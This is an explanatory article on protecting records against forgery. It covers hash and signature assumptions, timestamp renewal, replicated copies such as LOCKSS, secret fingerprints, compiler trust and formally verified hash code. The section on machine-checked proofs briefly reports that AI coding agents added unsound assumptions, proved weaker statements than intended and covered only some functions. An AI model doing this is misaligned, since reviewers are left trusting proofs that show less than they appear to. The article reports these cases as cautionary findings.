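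Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, is more alarmed. According to Denar's *Маск го загрижи светот*, a Macedonian news report, he told the *Guardian* that AI will almost certainly discover a method of breaking RSA on ordinary computers if one exists, though he did not claim that one does. In Gândul's *Peste timp va putea AI să spargă portofelele Bitcoin?*, a Romanian report from October 2026, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation goes further and urges people to prepare for ECDSA to be broken on ordinary hardware, within months in the worst case. He cites long-trusted mathematical conjectures that he says have recently been disproved.

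Aaronson and Aumasson are mostly talking about different things. RSA and ECDSA have the kind of structure that Aumasson says hash functions lack. Aumasson says that language models will not break any established scheme, but his reasons cover only ciphers and hash functions, and if anything they make RSA and ECDSA look more exposed.

False rumours have spread that these assumptions were broken. In October 2025 a viral post claimed that a quantum computer had cracked SHA-256, and its author admitted making it up, as Protos' *No, a quantum computer didn't break SHA-256 or Bitcoin* reports. In November 2026 Anthropic showed its lattice result to a few experts before publication, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*, and people on social media falsely announced that RSA had been broken.

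The warnings of early December are harder to dismiss. The US National Security Agency and a group of large technology companies urged everyone to upgrade their cryptography, and Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves might be breakable. Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge* reports that some of the AI-assisted discoveries that prompted the appeal are not yet public. US officials see no immediate, widespread threat. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi infers that someone has a significant capability, but not an outright break.

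As of early December 2026, researchers have published no practical attack by ordinary computers on RSA or ECDSA at the usual key sizes, and no collision for the full SHA-256. Someone choosing algorithms today should still worry about the signatures first.

### Why nobody can prove that a hash function is safe

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on almost every output it produces. Nobody has proved that any exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly.

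If P equalled NP, a forger could reverse any hash function. Given a digest, the forger would ask whether some file of a certain length that begins with 0 has that digest. This question is in NP because anyone shown such a file could check it quickly, so the forger would get a fast answer. The forger would then ask about each following bit in turn until they had a complete file with that digest. Proving that one-way functions exist would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which mathematicians have been trying to do since Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971.

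Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist. It would show that some problem in NP has no fast algorithm that gets every case right. The hard cases might be rare, and a hash function is no use if only a few digests are hard to reverse. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described different worlds we might live in. In one, P ≠ NP, yet typical cases of every NP problem are easy. In another, typical cases can be hard, but nobody can produce a hard problem together with its solution, as a person does when they hash a file. One-way functions exist in neither world, and nobody has ruled either out.

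Even a proof that one-way functions exist would not apply to SHA-256. The theory describes what happens as inputs and outputs grow without limit, but a SHA-256 digest is always 256 bits long. Colliding files exist, so there must be a very short program that finds a SHA-256 collision at once by printing two of them. Records that rely on SHA-256's collision resistance are safe only because nobody knows two such files.

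### Signatures that need only a hash function

A record-keeper who distrusts RSA and elliptic curves can sign with a hash function alone. Leslie Lamport described the simplest way in 1979. The signer picks 512 random values, two for each bit of a 256-bit digest, and publishes their digests as the public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and, for each bit, reveals one value of the pair if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The verifier hashes the revealed values and compares them with the public key. To sign a file with a different digest, a forger would have to produce at least one value the signer never revealed, which means finding a preimage of a published digest.

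Each key can safely sign only one file, because a second signature would reveal more of the secret values. The signer can prepare many keys in advance and publish only the root of a Merkle tree built over them. The main drawback is size: with SHA-256, a Lamport signature takes 8,192 bytes, while an ECDSA signature takes 64. In 2024, NIST standardised SLH-DSA, a more flexible descendant with signatures of roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes. These are too large for some uses but small enough for a log head that an operator signs once an hour.

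A log that uses hash-based signatures depends only on the security of its hash function, with no separate assumption for the signatures. The choice of hash function therefore matters more, since a break would undermine both the log and its signatures. In November 2026, an Ethereum research team recommended Keccak-256, a close relative of SHA-3. The team chose it for its nearly 20 years of public analysis and its wide security margin, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash*. They rejected SHA-256 because it does not behave enough like a random function for some signature schemes. For instance, anyone who knows the SHA-256 digest and the length of a secret message can compute the digest of a longer message that begins with the secret one.

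### Renewing a timestamp

Records often have to last longer than the functions that protect them. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta describe how to carry a timestamp from an old hash function to a new one. Suppose the facility stamped its file *x* in 2026 and received a certificate *c* that depends on SHA-256.

1. In 2035, while SHA-256 is still sound, the facility sends *x* and *c* together to a service that uses a newer function, and receives a new certificate *c′*.
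2. In 2040 somebody finds a practical second-preimage attack on SHA-256.
3. In 2050 a verifier checks *c′*, which shows that *x* and *c* both existed in 2035.
4. Nobody could forge *c* in 2035, so *c* is genuine, and *x* existed in 2026.

The facility has to include the file itself in the renewal. If it renewed only *c*, a forger in 2040 could make another file with the same SHA-256 digest and present it with both certificates. Renewal therefore means reading every stored file again. That takes a moment for a year of the facility's readings, but it would be a huge job for the Internet Archive.

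Haber and Stornetta advise timestamping a file together with its signature immediately after signing. This also protects the signature against later advances in factoring, because the timestamp shows that the signature existed when only the key's owner could have made it.

Renewal cannot repair a record that was fraudulent from the start. If the facility could already find SHA-256 collisions in 2026, it could obtain one certificate that matches two files, then renew it separately for each file in 2035, leaving both files with valid certificates.

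### The forger who stays silent

Haber and Stornetta's scheme depends on the service's maintainers keeping up with the state of the art in attacks, but they can keep up only with published attacks. Suppose a forger discovers the second-preimage attack in 2033 and tells nobody. In 2034 the forger makes a false file that fits the facility's certificate, and in 2035 sends both for renewal. The service has no reason to refuse. The renewal makes the forgery more convincing, because by 2050 the false file has a certificate under the newer function that is as good as the true file's.

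The damage from a secret attack depends on its type. A method of finding collisions endangers only records that the forger or a partner creates after discovering it. A method of forging signatures endangers every old timestamp token that is supported only by its signature. A second-preimage attack threatens the most records, because it affects every record that relies on the hash function, including those whose digests have already been printed in newspapers.

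People have kept methods of attack secret before. Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed in 1994 that his colleagues had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, about sixteen years before academics published it, and had stayed silent after consulting the National Security Agency. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, passed as a genuine Microsoft update by using an unpublished variant of the MD5 collision attack. But the general weakness of MD5 had been public for eight years by then, and anyone who had stopped using MD5 was safe from this attack.

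Public warnings of weaknesses have usually come early. A theoretical attack on SHA-1 was published twelve years before anyone produced a collision, so archivists had ample time to renew the protection on their records. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours to find, and the public learned of it in good time because Anthropic told the designers and then published it, though another discoverer might have done neither.

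Bitcoin thefts would give a partial warning that someone had broken ECDSA. Coinbase's advisers estimate, according to The Block, that about 7 million bitcoins sit in addresses whose public keys are visible. Those coins were worth about $350 billion in early December, and anyone who could compute the private keys would be tempted to take some, which people would notice. There would be no such warning if a government wanted to rewrite a treaty record and left the coins alone, or if an attacker could only find SHA-256 second preimages.

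Two practices narrow the gap. One is to renew on a fixed schedule, say every five years, rather than wait for news of a weakness, so that a forger with a secret attack has less time to use it on any given record. The other is to record two digests from the start, made with functions of different design such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. A false file must then match both, which is at least as hard as attacking the stronger function but may not be much harder. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that, with functions built like MD5 and SHA-256, joining two digests gives far less extra protection than their combined length suggests. After the lattice papers, the review group similarly advised combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one break cannot defeat them all. No combination helps if the forger has a general method of reversing computations, which could exist if P equalled NP.

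## Copies in many hands, and checks that need no mathematical assumption

Suppose the facility gives a full printout of its readings for 14 March to the grid company, the verifier and a dozen libraries. Anyone who later doubts the facility's version can compare it with another copy. The comparison uses no hash function, so unlimited computing power would not help a forger, who would have to find the printouts and replace them without anyone noticing. The drawbacks are that the copies take up storage space and the readings are no longer secret.

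### How many copies a forger must reach

Suppose *n* custodians each hold a copy, and the forger manages to alter any given one with probability *q*, independently of the others. A verifier who collects all the copies and believes the majority will accept the false version if the forger has altered more than half of them. The probability of that is

*P* = Σ<sub>*k* > *n*/2</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>,

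where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*.

| Chance of altering any one copy | 5 copies | 21 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.00014% | about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30% | 16% | 2.6% | 0.0013% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 98% |

Extra copies protect the record only if the forger's chance of reaching each one is below one half. Above that, they help the forger.

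Detecting a forgery is easier than identifying the genuine version, because a forger can avoid detection only by altering every copy, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Even if each copy has a 30 per cent chance of being altered, all five copies will be altered only 0.24 per cent of the time. But a disagreement does not show which version is genuine, and a vandal can cause one by altering a single copy. With 21 copies and a 10 per cent chance of alteration for each, at least one will be false 89 per cent of the time, so the verifier still needs the vote.

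The table assumes that the forger succeeds or fails with each copy independently. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that a single event alters all the copies together, the forger's chance of success is at least 1 per cent, however many copies there are. With 101 copies and *q* at 30 per cent, this shared weakness makes the forger nearly 800 times more likely to succeed.

Custodians can share a weakness without knowing it. If they all buy storage from one supplier, one flaw or one bribed employee exposes every copy. If they all use a file format that only one program can display, a corrupted version of the program can show readers a false text while the files stay intact. Custodians in one country must obey the same courts and ministries. One letter can also persuade many honest librarians that the old version was a mistake. Counting custodians is therefore less informative than asking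 what it would take to compromise two of them at once.

### Libraries that check one another

Libraries faced this problem when academic journals moved to the web. A library owned the printed journals it bought, but an online subscriber usually rents access to the publisher's copy, which the publisher can change or withdraw for everybody. A Stanford project called LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") lets each library keep its own copy again. Rosenthal and Reich (2000) described the prototype as a majority-voting system with far more copies than accidental failures alone would require.

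About 50 libraries had tested it by the time Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, proposed a new voting procedure to resist deliberate attack. Each library runs a cheap computer, called a peer, which checks a year's run of a journal about every three months:

1. The peer invites 20 others, picked at random from a list of peers it has recently dealt with.
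2. Each one that accepts hashes its own copy together with values that are new for this poll, so it cannot reuse an old answer, and returns the result as its vote.
3. The caller needs at least ten valid votes. If no more than three disagree with its own copy, it keeps that copy.
4. If no more than three agree, it fetches a copy from one of the peers that disagreed and counts again.
5. Any result in between raises an alarm, and staff at the libraries compare their copies.

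The alarm works because accidents and forgeries produce different votes. Accidental damage differs from one library to the next, so a damaged copy loses its poll overwhelmingly and the peer repairs it. A forger wants many copies to contain the same false text, and the votes become close as the number of altered copies grows.

The procedure also slows the forger down. Each vote requires a lot of computation. A newcomer joins a peer's list only after voting correctly in a poll that does not count its vote. Peers call polls on their own schedule, so even a forger with a million machines has to wait for each library's next poll. After each successful poll, a peer also adds some peers from institutions its operators know, which makes it harder for a forger to fill the list with accomplices.

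Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers and a forger with unlimited computing power. The forger knows all the protocol's settings and takes over some of the peers at the start. For up to 20 years the captured peers vote honestly while recommending only one another. They then attack for up to ten years, voting for the false text only when at most three honest peers are voting. The researchers counted the damage as irrecoverable if more than half of all copies, including those on captured peers, became false.

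When libraries refreshed 10 per cent of their lists from institutions they knew, the forger never caused irrecoverable damage while holding up to 34 per cent of the peers. With 35 to 40 per cent, the forger succeeded in at most 12 per cent of runs. At 34 per cent, the attack raised a reader's chance of getting a false copy by only 2.7 percentage points beyond the effect of the initial takeover. A forger who started with 8 per cent of the peers needed more than 16 years of preparation and another year of attack to damage a further 0.8 per cent of the copies. When libraries refreshed only 4 per cent of their lists from institutions they knew, irrecoverable damage became possible once the forger held a little under a quarter of the peers.

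The system was easier to obstruct than to corrupt. About 60 machines that only called useless polls could stop all 1,000 peers from completing their own. The peers would raise an alarm after nine months, which the researchers considered soon enough to repair any accidental damage, but they still called this performance inadequate and planned to improve it.

These are simulations, and Maniatis and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their forger uses the best available strategies. They also assume that libraries run several independently written versions of the software. If every library ran the same program, an attacker could use a single flaw to take over all the peers, and no setting in the simulations protects against that.

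LOCKSS polls use a hash function and short-lived encryption keys, so they depend on unproven mathematics, but only while a poll is running. Someone who breaks the hash function in 2040 can't change the result of a 2030 poll. There is also no old signing key to steal, because the designers expected long-term secrets to leak over the decades and avoided them. If the hash function failed, the libraries could still compare their complete texts word for word.

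### Film, glass and paper

All the LOCKSS copies are on computers connected to the internet, which is a shared weakness. A forger would have to travel to where an offline copy on a durable medium is kept in order to alter it.

| Medium | What it resists | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Film in the Arctic World Archive | Remote intrusion and obsolete disk drives | A magnifier for the printed guide; a scanner and decoding software for the data |
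| Glass plates from Project Silica | Water, heat, dust and electromagnetic interference | A microscope with a camera, and a trained decoding model |
| Printed books in deposit libraries | Remote intrusion and obsolete file formats | Eyesight and knowledge of the language |

The Arctic World Archive stores film in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. GitHub (2020), a company that hosts software projects, took a snapshot of all its active public repositories on 2 February 2020. Its Norwegian partner Piql wrote 21 terabytes to 186 reels, which reached the mine on 8 July. The film has frames that look like dense QR codes. According to the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*, Piql also prints a guide on the film that people can read under magnification.

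Piql says that nobody can delete or change the data on a developed film. Somebody with access to the mine and a film writer could still swap a reel, and a verifier in another country would be unlikely to notice. Checking a reel is also difficult, since the vault is 300 metres inside a mountain and takes deposits only three times a year. Piql used to manage the archive. According to the Arctic World Archive, the archive became an independent non-profit foundation in 2025, though it still uses Piql's film.

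GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) reports that, outside the mine, three libraries on three continents hold selected reels, and the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, an archive of source code, keep backups. The snapshot on the film contains only the latest version of each project's main branch, so it can't show how a program changed before 2020. For most projects, it also leaves out binary files larger than 100 kilobytes.

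Project Silica, a Microsoft research project, stores data in glass. A laser that fires extremely short pulses makes tiny marks in hundreds of layers, and a microscope reads them. The team's 2026 *Nature* paper, *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, reports storing 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. One laser beam writes 25.6 megabits a second, so it would take about 17 days to fill a plate.

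The team also found a way to use borosilicate, the glass in ovenproof dishes, which is cheaper than the pure silica it used before. In *Project Silica*, a presentation at the Library of Congress, Black (2026) gives its capacity as 2 terabytes. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* estimates from accelerated ageing tests that the data should last at least 10,000 years. Microsoft finished the research phase in 2025. Black says the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

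Reading the glass may be harder than preserving it. In borosilicate, neighbouring marks blur into one another, and the team uses a machine-learning model to tell them apart. A reader in a thousand years would need that model or enough known data to train another. Like film, the glass protects only the data written in it, so a forger can replace a real plate with a false one that also lasts 10,000 years.

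Printed books hold far less data, but readers need no equipment for them. Many countries require publishers to give copies of each book to designated libraries, a system called legal deposit. Six libraries can claim a copy of every book published in the United Kingdom, and one of them is Trinity College Dublin, which no British court or ministry controls. To falsify a book in all six, a forger would have to print convincing replacements and get them onto shelves in several cities, and private owners might still have genuine copies.

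### When the publisher or the archivist is the forger

The second edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia included an admiring article on Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's security police. After Beria's arrest and execution in 1953, the publisher wrote to subscribers and recommended that they cut out the pages with scissors or a razor blade and insert the enclosed replacements. These contained extra material on the Bering Sea. Subscribers abroad, including the library of the University of California, Berkeley, also received the letter.

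Most copies shared two weaknesses. Their owners lived under a government that could punish disobedience, and they all got their instructions from the same publisher. But the copies were in private homes and libraries, where the publisher could not change them. It had to tell every subscriber which pages it wanted destroyed, and foreign subscribers could keep both versions. Copies of the original article survive, and the letter has made it more famous. The publisher of an online encyclopedia can change an article for every reader at once without notifying anyone.

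The website archive.today, which saves copies of web pages and is unrelated to the Internet Archive, shows the danger of relying on a single custodian. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that in January 2026 the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to stop linking to the site when, on 18 February, evidence emerged that its operator had altered some saved pages, replacing an alias of the operator with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later the editors agreed to remove the almost 690,000 links. French Wikipedia also blocked the site, but an administrator declined to block it on every Wikimedia project without a wider discussion.

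The extent of the tampering is disputed. In the comments on Mitchsavl's article, the editor VampaVampa objected that the evidence concerned one unusual quarrel and that the debate had closed about seven hours after it appeared. Others replied that an operator who had altered pages once could do so again. Nobody can settle this by inspecting the site, since the operator controls every page on it. Another editor pointed VampaVampa to links they had posted to archived copies of the altered pages. Such copies would preserve the evidence even if the operator changed the pages back.

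The main objection to removing the links was that some pages existed nowhere else. Several editors proposed copying those pages from archive.today to Wikipedia's own platform. That would protect them from future tampering but would not undo any changes the operator had already made. Even if a hundred libraries download a page from one archive, their copies can show only what the archive was serving that day, not what the original website had published.

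The same limit applies to the US government data that outside libraries copied in 2025. The Harvard Law School Library Innovation Lab's *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data* (2025) reports that the lab had collected more than 300,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the federal government's data catalogue. The catalogue listed 301,000 datasets on 19 November 2024, 307,000 on 19 January 2025 and 305,000 on 30 January. The lab cautions that such changes can occur naturally when agencies reorganise their websites. It could not copy everything in the catalogue because some links were already dead.

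Hardy, in *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance*, says that forging government records was nearly impossible when agencies distributed them widely on paper, because too many genuine copies existed. Hardy's lab therefore signs each dataset and records where it came from. It packages the files in BagIt format, which includes a list of digests. The digests help detect accidental corruption, but according to the RFC Editor's *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, the format is not meant to withstand deliberate attacks, so protection against forgery depends on the signature.

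The signature covers only what happened after the lab signed, so it can't show that the lab copied a dataset correctly. If an agency's current version differs from the signed one, a verifier has two versions and no majority, and the agency may have published a legitimate correction. A copy that another library downloaded directly from the agency in January 2025 would be much more useful here than ten copies of Harvard's archive, although those ten would protect against losing the archive. That protection matters because the lab publishes its 311,604 datasets through one hosting provider, Source Cooperative.

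### A fingerprint that depends on a secret

A verifier may not have room for a full copy of a file. If they can read the file once while it is still genuine, and can keep a secret, they need to store only a few bytes to check it later, and the check will work even against a forger with unlimited computing power.

The method treats the file as a polynomial. The verifier divides it into *n* blocks, reads each block as a number *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub> smaller than a prime *p*, and picks a secret random number *r* between 0 and *p* − 1. The fingerprint is

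*F*(*r*) = *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*r* + *a*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*r*<sup>*n*−1</sup> mod *p*,

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. The verifier stores *r*, the fingerprint and the number of blocks. To check the file later, they compute *F*(*r*) again.

For example, suppose three of the meter's readings are 398, 405 and 412, with *p* = 2,003 and *r* = 10. The sum is 398 + 4,050 + 41,200 = 45,648, which leaves a remainder of 1,582 when divided by *p*. If the facility changes 412 to 312, the remainder becomes 1,597, so the check fails.

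A forger who guesses *r* can change two readings so that the errors cancel for that value. If the guess is 7, the forger lowers the last reading by 100 and raises the first by 894, the remainder when 100 × 7<sup>2</sup> is divided by 2,003. The false readings 1,292, 405 and 312 pass the check if *r* is 7 or 1,996, and fail for the other 2,001 values. No forgery of three readings can pass for more than two values of *r*, because subtracting the true polynomial from the false one gives a polynomial of degree at most 2, and a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* is zero for at most *d* values modulo a prime.

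For *n* blocks, the chance of missing a change is therefore at most (*n* − 1)/*p*. For a file of 10<sup>8</sup> blocks of 60 bits each (750 megabytes) and the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, that is at most about 4 in 10<sup>11</sup>. The secret and the fingerprint together take up 16 bytes. The bound comes from counting the values of *r* that would let a forgery pass, and the forger doesn't know which value the verifier picked, so this argument requires no unproven assumption about computation. Even if the verifier lets the forger try a million forgeries, the chance that any of them passes is at most about 4 in 100,000.

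The verifier has to keep the fingerprint secret as well as *r*. A forger who had the genuine file and the fingerprint could work out which values of *r* produce that fingerprint, and there are at most *n* − 1 of them. *r* must also be truly random, because a pseudorandom generator would bring back an assumption about computation. Sixty-one coin tosses are enough to choose *r*, and the verifier starts again if all 61 are heads.

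The check depends on keeping *r* secret, so the verifier cannot use it to convince anyone else. Once the verifier reveals *r*, anyone can change one block and adjust another to compensate, as in the example. The verifier could also have made up the fingerprint by choosing any *r* and computing the matching value for a false file. In a dispute over the 3 a.m. reading, the facility would have no reason to accept the verifier's 16 bytes. A published digest is weaker in that it relies on the hash function, but everyone can check it.

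Outsiders could rely on a group of verifiers instead. If 21 libraries each read the file and keep separate secrets, a reader can ask all of them and believe the majority. The calculation for full copies then applies, and so does the danger of shared weaknesses, but each library stores only 16 bytes. The fingerprints can't repair a damaged file, so somebody must still keep a good copy.

Libraries that already hold full copies can compare them in the same way without keeping any long-term secret. One library picks a new *r*, computes the fingerprint of its copy and sends both numbers to the other, which computes its own fingerprint using the same *r* and compares the two. If the second copy was fixed before the first library chose *r*, the chance of missing a difference is at most *n*/*p*. Each comparison uses a new *r*, so the old ones can be public. The libraries need a way to be sure that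 nobody changes the numbers in transit, such as a telephone call between people who know each other's voices.

### Timestamps that rely on limited storage

A secret fingerprint also lets its holder confirm that the file existed when they computed it, but only if they saw the file then. In 2004, Tal Moran, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma published a scheme that lets a record-keeper timestamp a document without showing it to anybody. Even a forger with unlimited computing power can't backdate documents at will, as long as the forger's storage is limited.

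Somebody broadcasts a random string of bits that is too long for anyone to store. The document determines which bits the record-keeper saves as the string goes by, and each verifier saves bits at secretly chosen positions. Years later, the record-keeper presents the document and the saved bits, and the verifier checks the bits at positions that both of them saved. Someone who forges a document after the broadcast probably didn't save the bits it requires and can no longer get them.

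Suppose the string has 10<sup>16</sup> bits. If the record-keeper and the verifier each save 10<sup>9</sup> of them, or 125 megabytes, they will have about 100 positions in common. A forger who saved half the string would know about 50 of those bits and have to guess the rest. The chance of getting all 100 right for a particular document is about 3 in 10<sup>13</sup>. The forger could try many wordings to find one that fits the saved bits, so the 2004 scheme chooses positions in a way that limits how many documents a given amount of storage can cover.

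The string is hard to make long enough. A string of 10<sup>16</sup> bits is 1.25 petabytes, which the Internet Archive could store many times over, and anyone who saved all of it could backdate whatever they liked. A string that exceeded the storage of a wealthy government would have to be vastly longer, and honest users would have to listen to it during the broadcast. But the forger also needs the storage at that time, because buying more disks or inventing better ones later would not recover the string.

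## What the verifier must still do and trust

Digests, logs and distributed copies are useful only to a verifier who can reliably check records against them. The verifier has to obtain the genuine digest or public key, compute a result, act on it, and understand the record. Cleverness helps a forger very little against some of these tasks and a great deal against others.

### Obtaining the genuine digest or key

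If the facility signs each night's digest, the verifier needs the facility's public key to check the signature. If a certificate authenticates that key, the verifier also needs the key of the authority that signed the certificate. The sequence has to end with a root of trust, which the verifier accepts without a further cryptographic check. A web browser's root of trust is the list of certificate authorities that comes with the software.

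The facility and the verifier can settle on the public key before any dispute by printing it in the agreement and each keeping a signed paper copy. Old software is harder to authenticate because its users rarely met its makers. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, prefers protected copies of the original media to copies from the internet, which a resourceful attacker could have altered.

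These checks are simple but require care. People who compare two digests by eye tend to look at the beginning and the end. To make a false key whose digest matches the genuine one in the first four and last four characters, a forger needs about 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) attempts, which a laptop can make in minutes.

The verifier is more exposed when a key changes. Three years into the agreement, the facility's engineer may call to say that a server failed and the old key is gone, and give the verifier a new one. A verifier who believes the story and accepts the key is relying on their judgement of the caller, and a practised fraudster or an AI system may be very convincing. The agreement can prevent this by stating that a new key is valid only if the old key signed it or two named officers deliver it in person.

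### Computing a digest by hand

SHA-256 uses only simple arithmetic, so a person can compute it on paper. Shirriff (2014), in *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper*, took 16 minutes and 45 seconds to do one of its 64 rounds. At that rate, hashing a day's 24 readings, which fit into a single 64-byte block, would take about 18 hours, not counting preparing the inputs for the later rounds. Checking reading 99 against the week's Merkle root means hashing 17 blocks, which would take about 38 eight-hour days. A one-megabyte file would take more than 30 years of continuous work. Shirriff adds that the arithmetic for elliptic-curve signatures would be "very painful" by hand.

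Hand computation is also error-prone. A reader who repeated Shirriff's round in a spreadsheet reported a mistake in one step. But a random slip almost always makes a genuine record fail, and has only about a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of making a forged record match, so accidental errors cause false alarms and don't hide forgeries. Hiding a forgery requires deliberate interference with the computation, and hashing real files requires a machine that somebody could tamper with.

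### A compiler that hides its own changes

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that a processor runs. A cautious verifier might read the source code of their hash program line by line and compile it themselves. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why that isn't enough. He attacked the compiler for the programming language C, which was itself a C program:

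1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it would add a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. He added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled the altered source, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

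From then on, the clean source always produced a compromised compiler. A forger could compromise the verifier's hash program in the same way, so that it reports a match for any file with a secret mark. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have attacked other tools, or even a processor's microcode, where a well-hidden change would be almost impossible to detect.

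Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different maker. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source *s*. The verifier first confirms that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *s*, then compiles *s* with the second compiler. The resulting compiler has different instructions from A but should behave as A is supposed to. The verifier uses it to compile *s* again and compares the output with A, bit for bit. The two files are identical if *s* describes A accurately and differ if A contains a hidden change. A can't interfere with either of the last two compilations because it takes no part in them.

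The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It also fails if the second compiler contains the same trap, so Wheeler suggests choosing one that is much older than A or runs on a different kind of processor. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source. If the source contains a trap, so does the binary, but a reader can find it in the source.

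Guix, a software distribution, takes another approach, described in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. It builds more than 22,000 packages from source, starting with a 357-byte program. Guix counts that program as source code because it also exists as a commented text file listing the same bytes, which a person could check in an afternoon. The "almost" in the headline of LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) is fair, since the program still needs a processor to run on.

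### Comparing unrelated devices

Few verifiers will rebuild their software from 357 bytes, but they can hash the same file on several unrelated devices, such as a phone, a ten-year-old laptop and a library computer, and compare the digests. A forger then has to compromise every device. The verifier should keep the published digest on paper until the end, so that a corrupt device can print it only if the forger planted it on the device beforehand.

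Older computers are easier to trust for this, as older compilers are. Shirriff also ran SHA-256 on an IBM 1401, a mainframe announced in 1959, using a program on 85 punch cards, according to The Register's *Chap mines Bitcoin with PUNCH CARDS and ancient mainframe* (2015). IBM could not have built in a trap for a function that appeared four decades later, although somebody could still have tampered with the cards. Amateurs can also write a new program themselves. One of Shirriff's readers, David Rabahy, built SHA-256 in an online spreadsheet and used NIST's worked examples to correct several mistakes until it gave the right answer.

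### Hash programs with machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can replace some of the trust in programmers. Appel, in *Verification of a Cryptographic Primitive* (2015), proved that the SHA-256 code in OpenSSL, a widely used library, computes what NIST's standard describes. He translated the standard into a formal language, and a program called Coq checked every step of the proof. A compiler that had itself been proved correct extended the guarantee to assembly language, one level above the processor's instructions. The verifier still has to trust the translation from assembly to those instructions, the processor and Coq. The proof does not show how hard SHA-256 is to break.

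A person also has to judge whether the formal specification matches the standard. Appel tested his by running an equivalent program on examples and comparing the results with those of other implementations. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine that AI coding agents wrote and proved to meet its specification, which was right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Only known test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), researchers rebuilt an AI agent's proofs about the memory safety of a SHA-256 library without any errors, but one specification was wrong about what happens after a failure, and the agent had covered only 11 of the 25 functions.

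In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write most of their proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. For SHA-3, the proofs run to 10,823 lines, while the core of the formal standard has 140. Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on the standard and the main theorems. They can't skip the theorems, because the agents still add unsound assumptions or prove something weaker than intended.

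The work also exposed a bug. When a program asked for SHA-3 output in several pieces, the code could write some bytes in the wrong place. Ordinary digests were unaffected. SymCrypt's own team found the same bug by comparing the outputs of different implementations, which takes less effort.

Users can overestimate how much of a library the proofs cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in two libraries known for formal verification. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and four were in the specifications and proofs. The unproved code included a routine for checking ML-DSA signatures that departed from the standard in two ways. A verifier might use such a routine to check a signed log head. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that the company has not yet verified all of libcrux, one of the two libraries, and states that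 the code repository lists what the company has proved.

### One log that counted as several

A check can be faulty even if its hash program is perfect. Sigstore is a system for signing software and recording the signatures in public logs, and developers use the sigstore-go library to verify them. A developer could set the library to accept a signature only if several logs had recorded it, so that one dishonest log would not be enough. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the library counted valid entries instead of separate logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy a two-log rule by forging two entries at different positions.

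The developers fixed this in version 1.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, lists every earlier version as affected and rates the flaw as medium severity. Sigstore's tool Cosign was unaffected only because it requires a single log, so it never had the protection that the flaw removed. If a verifier's software made the same mistake with a 7-of-10 rule for witnesses, one dishonest witness could satisfy the rule by signing seven times.

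A forger's intelligence does matter here, because finding such a mistake takes skill and the verifier may never have read the code. The thousands of findings in Anthropic's public ledger suggest that AI systems can search for software flaws on a large scale. A verifier can reduce the risk by checking records with a short, simple program and a second one by different authors, and by testing both on records that should fail. A test with two entries from one log would have exposed the flaw in sigstore-go.

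### When the digests do not match

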